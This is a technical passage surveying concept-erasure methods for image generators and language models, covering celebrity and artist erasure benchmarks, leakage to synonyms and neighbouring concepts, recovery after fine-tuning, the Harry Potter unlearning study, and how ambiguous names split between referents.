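Lu and colleagues built a test for celebrities that several later studies have adapted. They chose 200 people whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws recognizably, 100 to erase and 100 to keep. After the edit, an open-source celebrity detector from the GIF company GIPHY tries to name the person in each picture. Its accuracy should fall for the erased names and stay high for the retained ones. A harmonic mean combines the two:

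H = 2 / (1 / (1 − A_erased) + 1 / A_retained)

If a broken model turns every prompt into noise, the detector recognizes nobody, so the model scores 100% for erasing names and 0% for retaining them. The ordinary average of these scores is 50%, but H is 0.

Two further scores measure how well the model handles prompts in general. The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for a picture and its vector for the prompt, usually multiplied by 100. A higher score means a better match. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of pictures using numerical features that an image classifier extracts from them:

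FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of each set, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is low when the two sets have similar averages and similar variation. It doesn't measure whether a particular person is recognizable.

The UCE researchers used both scores to see how many artists they could erase. They started with 1,000 artists, erased some and protected the rest, then generated pictures for 30,000 ordinary captions.

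| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

Overall image quality held steady until about 100 erasures and then collapsed, though individual pictures began to change after about 50. The limit also seems to depend on the protected list. When Lu and colleagues used UCE on celebrities and protected only 100 names, quality suffered after more than ten erasures.

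Many studies also calculate the CLIP score for the erased name, and a lower score is taken to mean better erasure. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, warn that a ruined picture can pass for a successful erasure on this measure, since a picture of noise doesn't match "Tom Cruise" either.

Scores from different studies aren't comparable. On ordinary captions, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a CLIP score of 31.32 in the UCE study and 26.52 in the one by Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also calculate FID against pictures from the unedited model, which therefore scores 0 instead of 14.49.

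### A small module for each name

MACE (mass concept erasure) combines closed-form edits with a little training for each name. It takes a model and a list of phrases to erase, and produces one edited model. Lu and colleagues designed it to erase 100 concepts at once.

MACE's first step changes the outputs for the other words in the prompt, such as "smiling" in "a photo of Tom Cruise smiling", because their vectors also carry the name's influence. When the researchers replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the vector for the closing marker, the model still drew a puppy. MACE uses a formula like UCE's to give these other words the outputs they would have if the prompt contained a generic term instead of the name. It does not change the name's own vectors at this stage.

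In the second step, each name gets a small module that adjusts the key and value matrices. The adjustment is the product of two thin matrices, a technique known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A full matrix of 320 by 768 has 245,760 numbers, while the thinnest possible module for it has only 1,088. To train the module, MACE generates eight pictures of the person and uses another program to mark where the person is. Training then reduces

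Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

where A is the attention that each location pays to the name's tokens, M marks the person's location, and ⊙ multiplies the two location by location. The name gradually loses its influence over the part of the picture where the person would be.

This training concentrates on the later stages of generation, when the picture contains little noise. In the early stages, a portrait is only a vague outline that could become anyone, so a module that changed the outline for "Bill Clinton" could also spoil portraits of other people called Bill. Lu and colleagues listed Clinton as a name to erase and the actor Bill Murray as one to keep, and in their example pictures MACE removed Clinton's likeness while preserving Murray's.

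The last step merges the 100 modules into one pair of matrices per layer. Another closed-form calculation gives each name the output its own module would produce and keeps the outputs for protected words. The table shows the results when the researchers erased 100 celebrities without some of these steps.

| Version | Erased names recognized | Retained names recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.48% | 93.88% |
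| First step only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| Modules averaged, no focus on later stages | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| Modules merged by formula, no focus on later stages | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| Full MACE | 4.31% | 84.56% |

Averaging the modules erased almost everyone on the first list and most of the people on the second. Focusing on later stages made a large difference to both lists, probably because many celebrities share a first name or surname.

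MACE balanced erasing and retaining less well as the number of names grew from 10 to 100, so erasing thousands would probably be harder still. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) also notes that MACE requires a lot of computation and doesn't work on autoregressive models, whereas UCE works on any model with the right kind of cross-attention layer.

### Protecting people who aren't the target

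Much of the later work aims to limit damage to other concepts. As Wu and colleagues explain, *SPEED* (2025) restricts a UCE-style edit to directions that have almost no effect on the protected names. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the closed-form calculation to produce a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) multiply each matrix by a rotation instead of adding a correction to it. They based this on a small experiment with pictures of cats, in which halving all the weights in the matrices had little effect. Rotating a whole matrix changed what the model drew, while rotating its columns separately ruined the picture. Rotating the columns together preserves the angles between them, which the researchers think the model needs for good pictures in general. Their method erases 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

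Other methods leave the weights alone and act while the model generates a picture. This makes them easy to adjust, but someone who runs the model independently can leave them out. One of these is CARE, which Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An earlier method had recorded the value vector t for a name such as "Bruce Lee" and subtracted that direction from the prompt's value vectors. But t also contains information about faces in general, which other people's portraits need. CARE subtracts a different direction:

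d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ · t

The rows of B are the value vectors of M other concepts to be preserved, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the parts of t that those concepts share, which leaves a vector more specific to Bruce Lee. A smaller γ protects the other concepts more.

In the main test, the CLIP score for Bruce Lee fell from 30.77 to 18.42. Four other people had low FIDs (3.29 for Marilyn Monroe, 4.37 for Melania Trump, 5.07 for Anne Hathaway and 5.89 for Tom Cruise), and their CLIP scores stayed almost the same. Upman and colleagues didn't use a celebrity detector, so the scores don't directly measure how often a viewer would still recognize Bruce Lee.

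Too much protection can prevent the erasure. In a smaller run, γ = 0.05 left Bruce Lee's CLIP score at 29.99, close to its original value, while γ = 0.20 reduced it to 17.19. Protecting concepts too similar to Bruce Lee also weakened the erasure, because the method then preserved part of his likeness.

A harder test puts the erased person and someone else in the same picture. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) used prompts of the form "an image of [target] and [retained]", with Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk and Bill Clinton as the targets. Their method, NLCE, first weakens the target's direction in the key and value matrices and strengthens the directions of related concepts. It then finds the parts of the picture that still respond to the target's name and blanks out the model's internal features there.

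After NLCE erased the target's name, the GIPHY detector recognized the target in 0% of pictures for Kendrick and Musk and 1.33% for Clinton, and it recognized the companion in 93.33% to 96.67%. In the same test, MACE left the companion recognizable in only 65.33% to 78% of pictures, so a method that preserves other names when they appear alone can still damage them when they share a prompt with the target. GLoCE, an earlier method that also edits only part of the picture, did about as well as NLCE on celebrities.

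### A hundred requests, one after another

In the tests so far, the developer knows every name in advance. In practice, a company would receive requests over months or years and would have to edit the same model repeatedly. Wu and colleagues simulated this by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time, redirecting each to "person". They then had a model that interprets images name the person in each picture, without a list of options. The last column gives the CLIP score for 1,000 unrelated captions.

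| Method | Erased names recognized | Retained names recognized | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 21.96 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.15 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 |

UCE's perfect erasure score is meaningless, because by the end it turned every kind of prompt into black or noisy images. CEASE, Wu and colleagues' method, kept most of the celebrities it was meant to preserve recognizable. Its score of 65.9% is best compared with the 70.6% measured before the edits, since the judge couldn't name everyone even then.

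Part of the problem is that the celebrities' names share one replacement, "person". In the two-number example, redirecting "Tom Cruise" also changed the output for "person". The next celebrity's name would then be redirected to this altered output, and the errors could build up.

Wu and colleagues worked out how this happens. Each edit adds a matrix of the form α·βᵀ, where α and β are vectors. For a prompt's vector c, the edit adds α × (β·c) to the output, so β controls how strongly the prompt triggers the edit and α controls the direction of the change. The square of the total change contains a term for each edit and for each ordered pair of different edits. With 100 edits, 9,900 terms come from pairs and 100 from single edits. If the edits change the output in similar directions, the damage can grow much faster than the number of requests.

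CEASE adds two conditions to SPEED's calculation. An edit must not change the output for "person", the replacement for the erased name, and when earlier edits have noticeably affected the new target, it must also avoid the main directions of those edits. The first condition alone raised recognition of the retained celebrities from 54.4% to 65.2%, and adding the second raised it only to 65.9%. Wu and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion models, with at most 100 edits.

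### Thousands of names

Seo and colleagues erased 2,072 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including 949 celebrities. They erased 515 from the newer and larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, including 250 celebrities. The rest were characters and artistic styles.

ETC, a method for erasing names, first puts each name into thousands of different sentences and records how its vector varies. It then redirects the name to a blend of three other concepts. For example, it replaces Chris Evans with a mixture of Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth. A standard way of matching the vectors produced faces that looked like those three actors, but a simpler, less exact way produced a new face. With the simpler way, a blend of similar concepts can replace a name without giving the user another celebrity's likeness.

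A separate module performs the redirection. To discourage people from removing it, Seo and colleagues damage the layer that receives the text vectors and train the module to compensate. Without the module, the model no longer makes normal pictures.

Damage can look like erasure in automatic scores, so the researchers asked people whether the celebrity was still recognizable. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, 9.9% of answers were "yes" for erased celebrities and 68.8% for retained ones. For 3.5 Large, the figures were 23.1% and 72.9%. The study doesn't report ratings for the unedited models. SAFREE, another method in the same test, hardly erased anything, so its figures for retained celebrities, 90.1% and 96.0%, can serve as a rough substitute. By that standard, ETC made roughly a quarter of the retained celebrities unrecognizable.

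A smaller test erased 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of faces that the GIPHY detector recognized fell from 91.35% to 0.24% for the erased celebrities and from 90.86% to 89.37% for the retained ones. The larger tests used a different measure, but they suggest that preserving other people's likenesses becomes much harder as the list of erased names grows.

### Video

In a video, the model has to suppress a face in every frame while the person moves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EraseSAE*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They look for features that respond to one person more strongly than to the background or anyone else in the test. At each generation step, these features show where the person is in each frame. The sampler then changes its prediction only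 there:

ε(z, c) − s × (ε(z, c) − ε(z, n)) ⊙ M

Here c is the user's prompt, n is a prompt for a harmless alternative, and M marks the person's location. At s = 1, the sampler follows the alternative prompt inside the marked area and the user's prompt everywhere else.

Wang and colleagues tested erasing Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift from two video generators. After each erasure, the GIPHY detector recognized the target 8.0% of the time on average for CogVideoX-5B and 19.2% for HunyuanVideo. It recognized the other four people 58.6% and 61.5% of the time, respectively. The detector often missed all five people even in unedited videos, which helps explain why these figures are low for people the method was supposed to leave alone. The autoencoder has to learn each person's features before the erasure can begin, so erasing another person takes more work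 than adding a name to a closed-form edit.

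## What remains after a name is erased

After an image generator has been edited to stop drawing Tom Cruise when a prompt names him, a user may still get his face by wording the request differently. The edit may also distort other actors' faces or cause an attribute of the erased concept to appear on another object in the image. The model may also retain what it learned about Cruise if the edit only blocks the usual way of reaching it. These forms of erasure leakage need separate tests because a method that does well on one can do badly on another.

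### The same thing in other words

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied six erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their prompts name 79 kinds of everyday object, each with an optional size, color and material, such as "small red wooden car". Each attribute has three choices and can also be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. They made four pictures per prompt and used CLIP and three models that answer questions about images to check what the pictures showed.

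Erasing "car" should also erase "red car". Before the edits, CLIP detected the requested object in about 93% of the pictures. Afterwards it detected the object in 23% to 34%, depending on the method, and the object returned more often when the wording was further from the erased phrase. In one example, all six methods removed "a bird", but the edited models still drew "a red bird".

Erasing a category often had little effect on its members. After Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% before. In seven of the 11 categories, no method brought the figure below 81%. Kitchen items were an exception, at 59% to 66%. These results are what one would expect from edits that work on particular words, since "car" and "vehicle" have different vectors, though Saha and colleagues call them alarming.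 A studio that tried to erase all its characters with one general phrase would probably have the same problem, just as "copyrighted character" failed as a negative prompt.

Synonyms can also bring a concept back. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased ten kinds of object and then prompted for them with synonyms, such as "kitten" or "tabby" after erasing "cat". The unedited model produced the requested object 90% of the time. It still did so 68% of the time after erasure with UCE and 51% after erasure with ESD.

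In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) erased celebrities rather than objects. They erased ten at once, including Henry Cavill and Margot Robbie, and tested the result with 2,000 prompts at eight levels. The simplest level gives only the name. Other levels add a gesture, a companion or a whole scene, such as Cavill jogging across a bridge at dawn beside a man in a campaign T-shirt. The last three vary the framing, from a close-up of the face to a full-body shot.

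A model that interprets images scored each picture's resemblance to the erased person from 0 to 100. The average was 4.5 for UCE, 11.8 for ESD and 29.5 for ACE, a newer method. The averages combine all eight levels, so they don't show which kind of prompt brought the likeness back most often. Every prompt contained the name, which makes this an easier test than one using descriptions that never mention it.

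### Damage to the neighbors

Several methods for erasing "koala" from Stable Diffusion also left the model unable to draw a tree kangaroo properly. The example comes from Amara and colleagues, whose benchmark measures unintended damage to other concepts. It pairs each erased concept with others that look similar (tiger for cat), belong to the same group (guppy for goldfish), have a similar artistic style (Cézanne for Van Gogh) or often appear in the same phrase (moon for sun). The researchers tested five erasure methods, with more than ten prompts per concept and ten pictures per prompt.

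The table shows how often CLIP recognized the requested object or artist.

| Method | Erased objects | Similar-looking objects | Erased artists | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

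UCE did the least damage to neighbors, but it also removed the least of the objects and artists it was meant to erase. Damage to neighbors was greater among artists than among objects. For example, erasing Degas changed the pictures the model made in the style of Mary Cassatt.

The damage looks smaller on a different measure. In a test on 6,246 pictures, a language model wrote questions about each prompt, and an image model answered them from the picture. For concepts that should have survived the erasure, the score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 after UCE, 68.6 after AdvUnlearn and 67.9 after MACE. In one example, after MACE erased "cat", a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced the rocks and the sky without the tiger. That picture still gets points for the scenery because every detail in the prompt counts toward the score. The measure therefore probably understates the loss to someone who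 wanted a tiger.

People noticed the damage too. Eleven volunteers compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that the edit should have left intact. Each pair had one picture from the original model and one from the edited model. The volunteers generally preferred the originals for quality and saw fewer distortions in them. For UCE, they were closer to neutral on which picture better matched its label.

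Amara and colleagues' settings may have made some methods look worse than necessary. When a method required a replacement concept, they used an empty prompt instead of the closely related concept that Bui and colleagues favor. They also tried replacing Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and the celebrity pet Grumpy Cat with "Internet meme". Neither reliably helped, but both replacements are broad categories rather than closely related concepts.

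Explicitly protecting related concepts can weaken the erasure. When the researchers erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the list of concepts to keep, images of those animals improved, though some distortions remained. As the list grew, the model gradually began generating cats again.

### When properties move to other objects

Saha and colleagues also tested prompts that ask for an erased object and an unrelated one, such as a wooden bench and a bird. In the unedited model, the adjective describing the first object also affected the second in 35% of pictures, as measured with CLIP. Erasure made this fault more common, raising the figure to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (an adapter-based method called SPM).

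In the bench example, the bench disappeared and the bird became wooden. In another example, the researchers erased "couch" and asked for a large couch and a donut. All the methods still drew the couch, and the donut also took on the couch's size.

This probably happens because the edit targets the noun and leaves the adjective in the prompt. Cross-attention lets every part of the picture respond to "wooden", and if no bench forms, the bird is the main thing left for the word to affect. The attention maps fit this explanation, since the response to "wooden" moved from the bench's position to the bird.

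The study does not cover people. If the effect carries over to them, a model given a prompt for an erased actor in a leather jacket beside a friend would tend to put the jacket on the friend. An evaluation that uses a celebrity detector would count that picture as a successful erasure.

### Avoiding a concept or removing it

An edited model may fail to draw a church because it has lost the information about what a church looks like, or because the word "church" no longer retrieves that information. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first case removal and the second avoidance. Removal makes pictures of the concept unlikely however the model is guided. Avoidance interferes with how the prompt guides the picture, so the model can still draw the concept if it is guided there in another way.

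Both produce a picture without a church from an ordinary prompt, so the researchers needed tests that bypass the prompt. One searches for input vectors that might still bring the concept back. Others supply visual context, either by hiding part of a picture and having the edited model fill it in, or by having the original model start a picture that the edited one finishes. Another adds randomness during generation, in case the edit has only diverted the model from its usual path.

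The study applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested ten objects and three artistic styles. The first three columns show how often a classifier recognized the erased concept, and the last shows how often it recognized unrelated concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Input search | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
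| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

(ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes the others. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept.)

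The methods look almost equally successful with an ordinary prompt, but they differ on the other tests. UCE, RECE and ESD-x behave much as we would expect from avoidance, and gradient ascent comes closest to removal.

The images a model produces in place of an erased concept are another clue to whether the concept was removed or is only being avoided. After removal, the prompt should still steer the model toward the concept, but images of it are now unlikely, so the model should produce the nearest likely alternative, which should be much the same each time. After avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the model toward the concept, so the images should vary as they do without a prompt. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended toward one consistent replacement, while the two versions of ESD gave more varied images. This clue can mislead because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, avoidance can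 also produce a consistent replacement. UCE, for example, is designed to redirect every erased celebrity to "person".

The two categories are better understood as the ends of a scale. Task Vector resisted the input search but still filled in a hidden part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* recognizably. STEREO recovered the concept in only 3.2% of pictures when the original model had done the first five of the 50 steps, but in 21.2% when the original had done the first ten. This test also makes it easier for the edited model to produce the concept, because a picture begun by the original already contains some of it.

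General damage can also look like removal. The model edited by gradient ascent drew unrelated concepts recognizably only 52% of the time, so it was worse at drawing in general. But that can't account for the whole result, because the rate for the target concepts fell far more, from 78% before editing to about 1% after.

### Restoring part of the model's activity

An audit from November 2026 looks for traces of erased concepts in a model's internal activity. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders, the tool with which EraseSAE locates a celebrity in a video. The encoder E of such a network turns the activity h at one place in the half-formed picture into a much longer list of features, of which at most 32 can be active in this study. Its decoder D rebuilds the activity from them, and training reduces the error

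‖h − D(E(h))‖²

Because so few features can be active at once, each often comes to stand for something fairly specific.

The researchers trained the autoencoders only on the unedited model, which let them describe the edited model in the same terms. They compared responses to matched prompts, such as the same street scene with a cat and with a dog, and looked for features that responded less to the cat after the edit. They then restored some of the original response on about 30 of these features while the edited model ran, without changing its weights or the prompt. As a control, they applied the same values to randomly chosen features. A concept counted as recovered if it appeared at least 20 percentage points more often than with the control and passed a statistical test.

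They tried six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Eleven of the 78 combinations had too few suitable pictures. Of the other 67, 40 met the standard for recovery:

| Type of concept | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 26 of 28 |
| Artistic styles | 5 of 19 |
| Characters and logos | 9 of 20 |

After UCE erased "cat", for example, the detector found a cat in 76% of the pictures with the intervention and in none with the control. The rate for Pikachu did not exceed 25% with any method.

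The total of 40 is generous because it counts a combination if either of two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene worked. Separately, the rules recovered 22 and 37. The researchers also reused test scenes while developing the audit, and they call these results exploratory. When they fixed all the settings and generated new pictures for "cat" and UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, compared with none in the control. That is about 15%, below their standard for recovery. In another sample, human raters found a recognizable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 controls.

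Even after a clear recovery, the edited model may have kept its knowledge of cats, or the restored activity may have supplied it from the original model. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the intervention could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much information survived. A failed recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed either. The sparse features failed to restore most styles, but a simpler intervention using the average difference in all of the activity brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner.

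### What later training brings back

People who download an image generator often train it further on a few pictures of their own, perhaps to make it draw their dog. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that this can undo an erasure by accident. The researchers erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the edited model on four pictures of a dog. The table shows how often the gun returned in their basic test and in a harder one with prompts chosen to defeat the erasure.

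| Method | Basic test, before | Basic test, after | Harder test, before | Harder test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

On another hard test, though, ESD's rate fell from 47% to 24% after the training on the dog, so fine-tuning can also disrupt some of the inputs that defeat an erasure.

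Li and colleagues propose SHACE, a method that restricts where in the network the erasure takes place. An attention layer has several heads, which calculate attention in parallel, and ordinary fine-tuning changes some heads much less than others. When edited models were fine-tuned, the more stable heads ended up closer to their original behavior. SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads untouched so that the erasure has to rely on the rest.

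Without this protection, the basic test's success rate against the same erasure rose from 0% to 34% after fine-tuning. Protecting 30 random heads, or even the 30 least stable ones, kept the rate at 4%. On the harder test, the rate rose by 8 and 10 percentage points with these alternatives and by 6 with the most stable heads. Whether the erasure lasts therefore seems to depend more on holding some heads fixed than on which heads are chosen. Choosing the most stable heads did make the erasure stronger before fine-tuning, when the harder test succeeded 10% of the time with them and 28% to 34% with the others.

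The dog pictures contain no guns. Li and colleagues say that no existing weight-editing method can generally guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone trains the model on pictures of that concept.

### Making a language model forget Harry Potter

The best-known attempt to erase a fictional world from a language model is *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which tried to make a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 behave as if it had never trained on J. K. Rowling's books. Simply penalizing the model for correctly predicting the books' text would damage it. If the text reads "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", the model would mostly learn to misunderstand "my name is".

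They instead estimated what a model that had never read the books would write next. A language model, GPT-4, listed about 1,500 distinctive expressions with ordinary substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Tom" for "Ron". Llama then predicted the next words of the translated text. A second copy of Llama, which had received extra training on the books, showed which words the books made more likely. The researchers combined the two into a score for every possible next token:

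v_generic = v_base − α × max(0, v_extra − v_base)

Here v_base is the score from the ordinary model, v_extra is the score from the copy with extra training, and α was 5. If "Ron" scores 10 in the ordinary model and 12 in the copy, while "her" scores 7 and 6, the new scores are 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 for "Ron" and 7 for "her", so "her" becomes the word to learn. Fine-tuning then taught the model to give these ordinary continuations after the original text. ESD uses a similar formula for pictures, which also subtracts what the unwanted material adds.

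When asked who Harry Potter is, the altered model described him as a British actor, writer and director, and it completed a sentence about his two best friends with a talking cat and a dragon. It produced a fictitious person for the name, as an image generator does for Jolie Fuster. Eldan and Russinovich's familiarity score, which measures how much the model's continuations reveal about the books, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general tests dropped by at most a few points. They did find a few leaks. For instance, the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They published the model so that others could look for more.

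Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that a good deal more knowledge remained, although some of the forgetting was robust. The edited model's familiarity with the books stayed below the original's when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Editing the model also worked better than telling the original to act as if it didn't know the books. But on trivia questions about the books, the edited model did about as well as the original, and slightly better when it had to write short answers. A simple classifier could also read the correct answers to easy questions from the edited model's internal activity as accurately as from the original's.

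The two kinds of test give different results because they measure different behavior. A high familiarity score requires the model to produce distinctive words from the books, which the fine-tuning trained it not to do. Answering a trivia question requires a fact, and the question often contains some of the distinctive words already. Further training on excerpts totaling about 10% of the books also brought the edited model's familiarity close to the original level.

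The edit also weakened the model's recall of English mythology and of the production of the Harry Potter films. In examples from *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), the model's outputs include claims that no book series called "Harry Potter" exists and that a different author wrote one of the novels. These outputs give false information about a real author, whereas a model never trained on the books might respond that it has no information about them.

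The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that resistance to a determined adversary may be too high a standard for erasing a large body of text, and that performance on average prompts may be a better one. The looser standard is reasonable for a company that mainly wants to stop its assistant from continuing the novels. But the trivia results are a problem even under that standard, because a question about a famous book is an ordinary prompt. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) improved the method and tested it under attack, but neither the improved method nor those it was compared with have a theoretical guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

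### More robust methods and their cost

Developers have responded by including adversarial examples in the training, as in Receler and AdvUnlearn, so that the erasure also covers inputs that would otherwise bring the concept back. Both methods erase more. In the benchmark by Amara and colleagues, synonyms for erased objects still produced them 20% of the time after Receler, compared with 68% after UCE.

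This erasure often damages related concepts too. Receler did the most damage to similar artists, and it reduced recognition of other members of the same group, such as the guppy after "goldfish" was erased, from 92% to 37%. Similarly, in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, the three methods that best resisted the input search were also the worst at drawing unrelated concepts.

Pham and colleagues reply that the damage comes from the way developers add variety. If training redirects "Henry Cavill waving" to "a man", the model learns to erase the waving along with Cavill. Their method keeps the context on both sides, so that "Henry Cavill waving" becomes "a man waving", and the training error is

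‖ε_new(context + name) − ε_old(context + replacement)‖²

where the two terms are the edited and original models' noise predictions. As the context is the same in both, most of the difference to be removed concerns Cavill.

They compared this with simply adding varied prompts when erasing five kinds of object:

| Method | Erased objects absent | Other objects recognized |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 89.1% | 47.0% |
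| ESD with varied prompts | 98.7% | 35.0% |
| ESD with paired contexts | 95.4% | 73.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100.0% | 45.9% |
| AdvUnlearn with paired contexts | 98.8% | 73.2% |

Pairing erases slightly less but preserves far more of the other objects. The test favored pairing in one respect, because few of the objects were closely related. The erased ones included churches and parachutes, and the preserved ones included golf balls and a breed of dog.

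The celebrity experiment is harder, because the 15 people to preserve are also celebrities. The scores run from 0 to 100, and the arrows show the change when the researchers added their method:

| Method | Resemblance to erased celebrities | Preservation of other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 → 5.5 | 31.7 → 46.2 |
| AP | 13.6 → 6.1 | 15.0 → 51.2 |
| UCE | 4.5 → 2.8 | 31.4 → 24.4 |
| ACE | 29.5 → 13.5 | 76.7 → 75.1 |

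Paired contexts improved both erasure and preservation for ESD and for AP, a method that looks for vulnerable concepts to protect. With them, UCE erased more but preserved less on this measure, though it improved on three others. ACE kept most of its high preservation score while its resemblance to the erased celebrities fell by half. This is the best evidence here that stronger erasure need not ruin neighboring concepts. Paired contexts also helped when the researchers added noise during generation. Resemblance to the erased celebrities was then 39.6 for AP alone and 14.9 with paired contexts, so some of the likeness still returned.

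In 50 comparisons with the original methods, covering celebrities, objects, characters, nudity and styles, the paired versions did better in 37, tied in 6 and did worse in 7. For Mario, UCE left more resemblance with the addition (26.6) than without it (21.8).

How much damage is acceptable depends partly on what the erasure is meant to remove. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove related styles, such as Edvard Munch's. A developer could reasonably choose either, but Lu and colleagues judge that current methods don't offer enough control to enforce that choice.

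## What a short prompt leaves for the model to decide

A conference organizer who types "Michael Jordan" knows which man they mean, but the name fits both the basketball player and the machine learning researcher. The model fills in whatever a prompt leaves open from its training data.

### A sum over possible referents

If a prompt has several possible referents r, the probability of an output is

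p(output | prompt) = Σ p(r | prompt) × p(output | r, prompt)

The first factor is the weight the model gives to a referent, and the second is how likely the output is given that referent. For an image generator, the weights describe how its pictures would divide between the player and the researcher over many attempts. The generator doesn't calculate them as a separate step.

The user also has weights, usually 1 for the person they mean and 0 for everyone else. When the model's weights differ from these, it may draw the wrong person. The sports fan and the organizer type the same words, so no fixed weights can suit both. Suppose 90% of users are fans who want the player, the rest are organizers, and the model draws the player 90% of the time. It then fails 10% of the fans and 90% of the organizers, or 18% of all users. If it always drew the player, it would fail only 10% of users, but that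 would include every organizer.

It is hard to observe how much weight users give to each possible meaning of a prompt. *MineTheGap* (2025) approximates the range of pictures people expect by generating variations of the prompt with different plausible meanings. Researchers can then compare the model's pictures with this range without surveying users, but the variations are only a guess about what users have in mind.

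Adding a detail to the prompt should change the odds between two referents:

new odds = old odds × p(detail | player) / p(detail | researcher)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the name alone is nine times as likely to mean the player as the researcher, and each added detail, such as "giving a lecture", is six times as likely with the researcher as with the player.

| Prompt | Odds, player to researcher | Chance of the player | Chance that at least one picture in four shows the researcher |
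|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 9 to 1 | 90% | 34% |
| Name and one detail | 9 to 6 | 60% | 87% |
| Name and two details | 9 to 36 | 20% | Over 99% |

The second detail has its full effect only if it adds new information, so "at a whiteboard" would contribute much less after "giving a lecture". The last column also assumes that the four pictures are independent draws, but guidance tends to suppress the less common referent, so a real batch might show the player four times.

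### Added words bring their own content

An image generator given "Michael Jordan, not the basketball player" may still draw a basketball, because it responds to the word "basketball" even when the phrase rules out the athlete. This calculation leaves out that effect, since it treats a detail only as shifting weight from one referent to another.

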